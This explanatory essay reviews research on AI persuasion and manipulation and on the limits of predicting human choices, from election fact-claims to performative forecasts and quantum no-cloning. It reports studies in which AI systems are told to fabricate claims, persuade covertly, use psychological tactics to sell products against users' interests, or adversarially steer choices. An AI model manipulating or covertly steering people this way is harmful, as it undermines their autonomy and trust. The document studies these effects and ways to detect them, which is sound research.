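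The AI systems were no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters when the researchers made them write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. They normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the number of factual claims the AI systems made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

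The group's earlier experiments, with 76,977 people and 19 language models, support the same conclusion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models were 27% more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence than when just told to be persuasive. Telling them to reframe the issue in moral terms made them less persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the listener added only 0.43 percentage points, so a detailed model of each person's weaknesses seems to have contributed little. The number of claims the models made explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between conditions, and 75% among models that AI companies had already trained for conversation.

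We can't tell from these figures how much of the persuasion is rational, because a large number of claims can persuade people in different ways. Suppose a listener thinks a policy is equally likely to be good or bad, and each claim she hears is 1.02 times as likely to be true if the policy is good. By Bayes' rule, 12 independent claims, if she accepts them all, should make her 56% confident that the policy is good, and 37 should make her 68% confident. Another listener might not weigh the claims, and assume instead that anyone with so much to say must be right. Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations, or rule out a third, that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener.

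In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. It is not irrational to believe a plausible claim that you have no way to check, so these results don't necessarily mean that listeners were thinking carelessly. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to be what persuades people. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to fabricate information slightly increased its share of inaccurate claims but did not make it more persuasive.

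People would show irrationality more clearly if they failed to consider who is speaking. An AI system told to argue the opposite case could probably produce just as many claims, so the number of claims is weak evidence about the policy. However, Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI system, which made it harder for them to take this into account.

Long, rapid messages may also leave people less time to think of objections. If so, the AI systems' effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders', because opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster. But the AI effect faded proportionally less, falling from 12.9 to 1.9 points after five to ten months, while the human effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. However, slowing the AI systems down also made their messages shorter and their conversations less enjoyable, so we can't attribute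 the whole loss of persuasiveness to the smaller number of claims.

Information explains people's actions less well than their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), talking to an AI system made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Prompts that emphasised information had relatively larger effects on opinions but not on actions, and learning something was strongly associated only with changes of opinion. Something else probably contributes to action, but it need not be irrational, since a person who already supports a cause may only need to be asked.

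In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI system told to describe what donations achieve raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Participants rated the AI system higher on all seven possible reasons for giving, including emotional ones, so these ratings don't show that information in particular caused the larger increase.

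The non-rational share of AI persuasion therefore remains unknown. Researchers could estimate it better by keeping the number of claims fixed and varying their quality. Listeners who weigh the evidence should respond mainly to strong claims, while listeners who go by the number of claims should respond about equally to strong and weak ones.

### Using the same models to protect people

A model that predicts people's mistakes can also help them avoid some. Li and Yin used their behaviour model to alter explanations so that people would follow good AI recommendations and reject bad ones. They estimated the best decision in each case by combining the AI recommendation with the judgement people made without help. Accuracy improved significantly in three of the four tasks, but not in spotting toxic text, where people were already more than 80% accurate. The participants did not know that Li and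 Yin had altered the explanations, so this was still covert steering, even though it was towards better answers.

Another use is to detect manipulation. Dezfouli called his team's research theoretical in *AI's influence on human decision making* (2021), a news release from CSIRO, the Australian research agency where he worked. He said it would help people detect and avoid patterns that others could misuse. George, Iyer and colleagues have since proposed a way to detect manipulation in *Attractor Inversion*. They used networks of four units, small enough to interpret, to model people's choices in two games like Dezfouli's. From each network they calculated the preference a player would settle on if an option kept giving no reward. This preference was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under an adversary, where zero means indifference.

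An auditor could fit the same kind of network to the activity logs of an app's users and look for preferences outside the normal range. George and colleagues also found that a player's preferences in ordinary play helped predict how susceptible they would be to an adversary, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% of players who resisted had been nearly indifferent beforehand. But these results come from laboratory games, and an auditor of a real shopping app would also have to distinguish deliberate steering from harmless changes in rewards, such as a seasonal sale.

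None of these experiments tested whether a model could detect a person's bias and protect them with a warning. Some indirect evidence suggests that awareness may not be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In the trial of manipulative assistants, more people noticed signs of a hidden motive when the assistant used psychological tactics to sell products, but harmful switches were about as common as without those tactics. For some biases, such as anchoring, it would also be hard to decide whom to warn, because existing tests don't reliably show who is susceptible. A fair test would randomly assign people to receive a personal warning, a general one or none, and compare their decisions when real money was at stake.

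## What would remain unpredictable to any model?

The adversary in Dezfouli's first game controlled the rewards, but people still chose the square it was steering them away from 30% of the time. A better adversary might have steered them more reliably, and a better forecaster might have predicted when they would resist. But four things can keep any forecaster from always being right: noise in people's choices, missing information, people's reactions to the forecast and, more speculatively, the physics of measuring a brain.

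None of these limits is specific to irrational behaviour. The students' keyboard bids, which rose with their social security digits, were irrational but partly predictable, whereas a perfectly rational player of matching pennies would be as unpredictable as a coin flip. People who try to choose randomly do it imperfectly, so they are slightly easier to predict than a coin. Telling a preference from a mistake is a separate problem, because both explanations predict the same choices.

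### Choice noise

Suppose a person chooses A over B on 70% of occasions, and nothing the forecaster can observe distinguishes one occasion from another. The forecaster can do no better than predict A every time and be right 70% of the time. The best probability to give A is also 70%, for an average negative log-likelihood of

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.611.

Giving A a probability of 80% would raise the score to 0.639, and 60% would raise it to 0.632. A more powerful computer with the same information could not score below 0.611.

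This limit applies to single choices, not totals. If her choices are independent, she will pick A between 61 and 79 times in about 95% of runs of 100 choices. A shop that only needs to know how much to stock may hardly notice the noise.

The limit also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose she chooses A 95% of the time after a good night's sleep and 45% of the time after a bad one, and that she sleeps well half the time. A forecaster who knows how she slept will be right 75% of the time, with a score of 0.443. Her behavior is the same as before, but some of what looked like noise was the effect of sleep. Similarly, Centaur beat the estimated noise ceiling in two experiments because the estimate ignored people's earlier choices.

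The same is true inside the brain. In the simulated network that Rolls describes, an observer who saw only the two options would have to treat the random firing as noise, but one who could also see the neurons beforehand could use it as information about the choice.

An observer who could see every neuron would still face randomness at a smaller scale. Neurons produce electrical signals by opening and closing ion channels, tiny pores that let charged particles through. *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology* (Braun, 2021) reviews recordings of single channels. The voltage across the cell's membrane sets how likely a channel is to open, but researchers have found no regularity in when it does. The switching depends strongly on temperature, which suggests it comes from the random thermal motion of molecules.

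Much of this randomness averages out. If 100 independent channels are each open half the time, the share open at any moment typically varies by about 5 percentage points around 50%. With 10,000 channels, it varies by only 0.5 points. But a neuron fires when its voltage crosses a threshold, so when the voltage is already close, a small fluctuation can determine whether it fires. Braun's best example is a cell that sharks use to sense electric fields. Its voltage rises and falls in a regular rhythm that nearly reaches the threshold, and noise determines which peaks produce a signal. The gaps between signals therefore cluster around whole multiples of the rhythm's period.

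It is less clear how often such events decide what a person does. Braun acknowledges that, at higher levels of the brain, true randomness is hard to distinguish from many unknown influences. He suggests that noise keeps the brain flexible enough for free decisions, but this is not an experimental result. Such events probably matter most when two options are evenly matched.

### Missing information and unforeseen events

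Most forecasts of people's lives are far from perfect for more ordinary reasons. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge, which the researchers organised around a long-running study of American children born around 2000. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They included interviews with parents, teachers and children, psychological tests, and home visits.

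The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families, so that teams could train their models, and used withheld families to score the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions. The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (squared error of always predicting the average).

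An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be if you predicted the average, because the square root of 1 − 0.2 is 0.894.

A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the winners and better than many other entries. It used the mother's education, marital status and race or ethnicity when the child was born, plus the outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. The predictions were usually wrong about the same families, especially those who went through a less common event such as an eviction. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible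 and portable approach* cautions against comparing R² between the yes-or-no outcomes, because evictions happened to 6% of the families and layoffs to 21%.

Two different problems could have caused these errors. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate them with a formula:

average squared error = variation among people with identical data + squared error in predicting the average for such people.

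Suppose two children have identical records, but one has a grade average of 2 and the other has a 4. Their mean is 3. A model that predicts 2.5 for both has squared errors of 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.25. Of this, 1 comes from the difference between the children and 0.25 from predicting 2.5 instead of 3. A better model could remove the 0.25. Only new information that distinguishes the children could remove the rest, so Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error. Like choice noise, it is irreducible only for a given set of data.

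To find out what the data had missed, they interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or worse than the winning model predicted. Some of the explanations involved events after the age of nine. One girl started to struggle at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. A boy whose predicted average was 3.15 got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

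Other explanations involved facts that the study could have recorded earlier but either missed or recorded too crudely. One girl did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when she was young. Another rated her relationship with her mother "not very close", the lowest available answer, but in the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her predicted average was 2.71 and her actual average was 1.25.

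These explanations came after the fact, and some children lose a parent without falling behind at school, so the interviews can suggest causes but can't establish them. The interviews also produced no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. A model given thousands of unusual details would need data on more people to learn what each detail means. Even 1,000 variables form 499,500 pairs whose combined effect might matter, and the teams had grades for only 2,121 children to learn from.

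More recent attempts have used much larger records and more powerful models. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One dataset was a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The other came from government registers with information on the work, income, housing and relatives of about six million people.

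The score, F1, combines two percentages. Recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified, and precision is the share of its predicted births that actually happened:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, which gives an F1 of about 0.76.

| Prediction based on | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
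| A few demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| People's stated intentions alone | 0.64 | Not recorded |
| A fine-tuned language model | Not tested | 0.57 |
| The best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated limit set by biological chance | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey group. But the register model also had a larger error when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people. Asking people whether they planned to have a child predicted births better than decades of records about them. Training the register model on more people would not have helped much, since it improved little after the first 100,000 cases. Adding its predictions to the survey model raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both kinds of data.

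The estimated limit comes from a simulation in which couples who want a child always try to have one. The range reflects different assumptions about how many births result from failed contraception. Whether a couple conceives in a given month, and whether the pregnancy ends in a birth, is partly chance. Better medical data might make some of this predictable, but the simulation also leaves out job losses, break-ups and changes of mind. It does show that some of the unpredictability has nothing to do with how people decide, since two couples could make the same choice for the same reasons and still have different outcomes.

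The researchers submitted their models in 2024, so a newer language model might do better. Language models already have a clear advantage on some tasks. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned one on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans, written as text. It predicted the type of a person's next recorded event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. This task is easier than the Dutch one in one respect, because there is always a next event to predict. Some events also follow others almost automatically, such as leaving military service after joining it.

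*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) reports that a model trained on Danish registers predicted early death and aspects of personality much better than earlier models. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that predictions based on essays by people born in Britain in 1958 were close to or better than those based on genetic data or expert assessment. More capable models can therefore reduce errors from poor learning and extract information from sources that older methods could not use, but they cannot supply facts that nobody recorded. For example, a school survey won't contain a death in the family next year, although medical records may make it partly predictable. Forecasting a shorter period and updating the forecast as things happen would help with such events.

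### When people hear the forecast

In all these studies, the researchers kept their predictions from the people concerned. People who hear a forecast may change their behaviour because of it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, found that a public prediction can often still come true if the forecaster allows for this reaction in advance. Herbert Simon published a similar analysis of election forecasts in the same year.

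Suppose a traffic service announces that a share p of commuters will take a certain bridge. Some people avoid the bridge when they expect a queue, so the share that actually takes it is

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p.

If the service announces that 80% of commuters will take the bridge, only 40% do. If it announces 40%, 60% do. The forecast is right only at a fixed point, where the announced share equals the share who take the bridge. Setting p = 0.8 − 0.5p gives 1.5p = 0.8, so p is about 0.533, and a forecast of 53.3% would be correct.

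*Performative Prediction* (2023) explains Simon's argument that at least one announced forecast will prove correct whenever people's reactions change smoothly with the announcement. On a graph with the announced share along the bottom and the resulting share up the side, correct announcements lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. When the announced share is 0%, the result can't be below the diagonal, and when it is 100%, the result can't be above it. A curve without breaks must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

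Even when a correct announcement exists, the traffic service might not find it by announcing each day whatever happened the day before. If it started with 80%, its forecasts would be 80%, 40%, 60%, 50%, 55% and so on, getting closer to 53.3%. But if commuters reacted twice as strongly, with R(p) = 1 − p, the forecasts would alternate between 80% and 20% forever, although 50% would be correct. A more capable model could learn how people react and announce the correct number from the start.

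No model can publish a correct forecast when there is no fixed point, that is, when people's reactions would make any forecast wrong. Suppose many commuters use an app that sends them over the bridge if the published forecast of bridge use is below 50% and diverts them otherwise. If 70% take the bridge in the first case and 30% in the second, every possible forecast is wrong. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who think that real reactions often jump like this, so the 1954 result rarely applies. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

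A forecast can also come true and still be bad. Suppose a bank's customers believe whatever probability of a bank run a forecaster announces, and their reaction makes that probability correct. If she announces 50%, there will be a run half the time, and her average squared error will be 0.25. If she announces 0% or 100%, her error will be zero. All three forecasts are correct, but 50% has the largest average error of any she could announce. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a forecast can pass very demanding tests of this kind of correctness and still have the largest possible error.

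In this example, a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer 0% to 100%, although the bank's customers would. She may even have a reason to announce something false. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that the announcement with the best expected score is usually not a fixed point. If the chance of a single event is 0.8 − 0.5p, announcing 52.5% gives a slightly lower expected squared error than the correct 53.3%, because it moves the true chance a little further from 50%. The gain here is tiny, but the scoring rule rewards the forecaster for making people more predictable as well as for predicting them.

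When a single person faces a yes-or-no choice, there may be no prediction you can announce to them that will come true. In the 1960s, the philosopher Michael Scriven described a person determined to do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts. If you tell her she will take the bridge, she takes the tunnel, and vice versa. You could still predict her choice correctly if you kept the prediction secret from her.

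Announcing a probability helps only if her chance of taking the bridge changes gradually with the number she is told. If she is told the probability is p and takes the bridge with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 50% is correct but doesn't indicate which route she will take. If she always takes the route given the lower probability, and takes the tunnel when told 50%, no announced probability is correct.

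Scriven argued that secrecy might not be enough either, because she could work out the prediction herself if she had the same information and computing power as the forecaster. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that this argument requires both of them to have enough time to finish their calculations, which isn't guaranteed. The forecaster may have to work through her calculation to predict her, while she has to work through the forecaster's.

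The contrary person's behavior doesn't require a mysterious mind, or even a human one, because a two-line computer program can do the same thing by printing "no" when it receives "yes" and "yes" when it receives "no". Anyone who reads the program knows what it will do in each case, but no predictor, however capable, can give it a correct prediction of its own output.

### Facts that a forecaster cannot measure

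People can't react to a forecast that is kept secret, but a perfect forecast might still require knowing the exact physical state of a person's brain. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) considers whether physics allows anyone to learn that state without destroying or changing the person. He describes the essay as exploring an idea he remains sceptical about.

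Aaronson is mainly interested in whether human choices might be so unpredictable that even the best possible observer could not give reliable probabilities for them. He calls this Knightian unpredictability, a term he takes from economics. It is stronger than the ordinary randomness of radioactive decay, where nobody can say when an atom will decay but physicists know the probabilities precisely.

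The argument relies partly on the no-cloning theorem, which says that no machine can copy every unknown quantum state. Call two states of a particle 0 and 1, and suppose a machine copies both correctly, turning 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. A particle can also be in a combination of the two, which we can write as 0 + 1 if we leave out the constants that set the probabilities. Quantum mechanics requires the machine to act on each part separately, so the result is 00 + 11. Two true copies of the combination would instead be

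(0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 00 + 01 + 10 + 11.

This is a different state, so the machine has failed to copy the combination. Measuring the particle first doesn't help, because measurement generally changes an unknown state and reveals only part of its information.

This limits predictions of human choices only if brains amplify some of these microscopic details enough to affect what people do, as a neuron close to its threshold amplifies small fluctuations. The forecaster must also have no other way to learn the details and no reliable probabilities for them. Aaronson suggests that the probabilities could be missing because the details trace back to the initial state of the universe, which the laws of physics do not specify. If the forecaster did have reliable probabilities, the details would only add to choice noise.

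Each premise is open to challenge. Braun traces the randomness of ion channels to thermal motion and sees no need to invoke quantum uncertainty. If he is right, a forecaster might in principle be able to measure the details that matter. Brains may also have stable statistics even if nobody can copy their exact state. Aaronson accepts that forecasters can arguably give well-calibrated probabilities for the weather, even though chaos makes it hard to predict in detail, and the same may be true for people.

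Another difficulty is deciding what counts as leaving the person intact. Aaronson asks whether a forecaster may replace each neuron with a microchip that does the same job, which would make the brain much easier to read. The answer depends on how we would know that the chip does the same job, and checking this may require the information the forecaster could not get.

Aaronson thinks the question is empirical and that nobody can answer it yet. His idea would be wrong if outside observers could predict human brains as well as they can predict a computer with a random-number generator, getting the probabilities right even when they can't predict each outcome. A more capable AI system still could not get around the no-cloning theorem, but it might show that forecasters don't need to.
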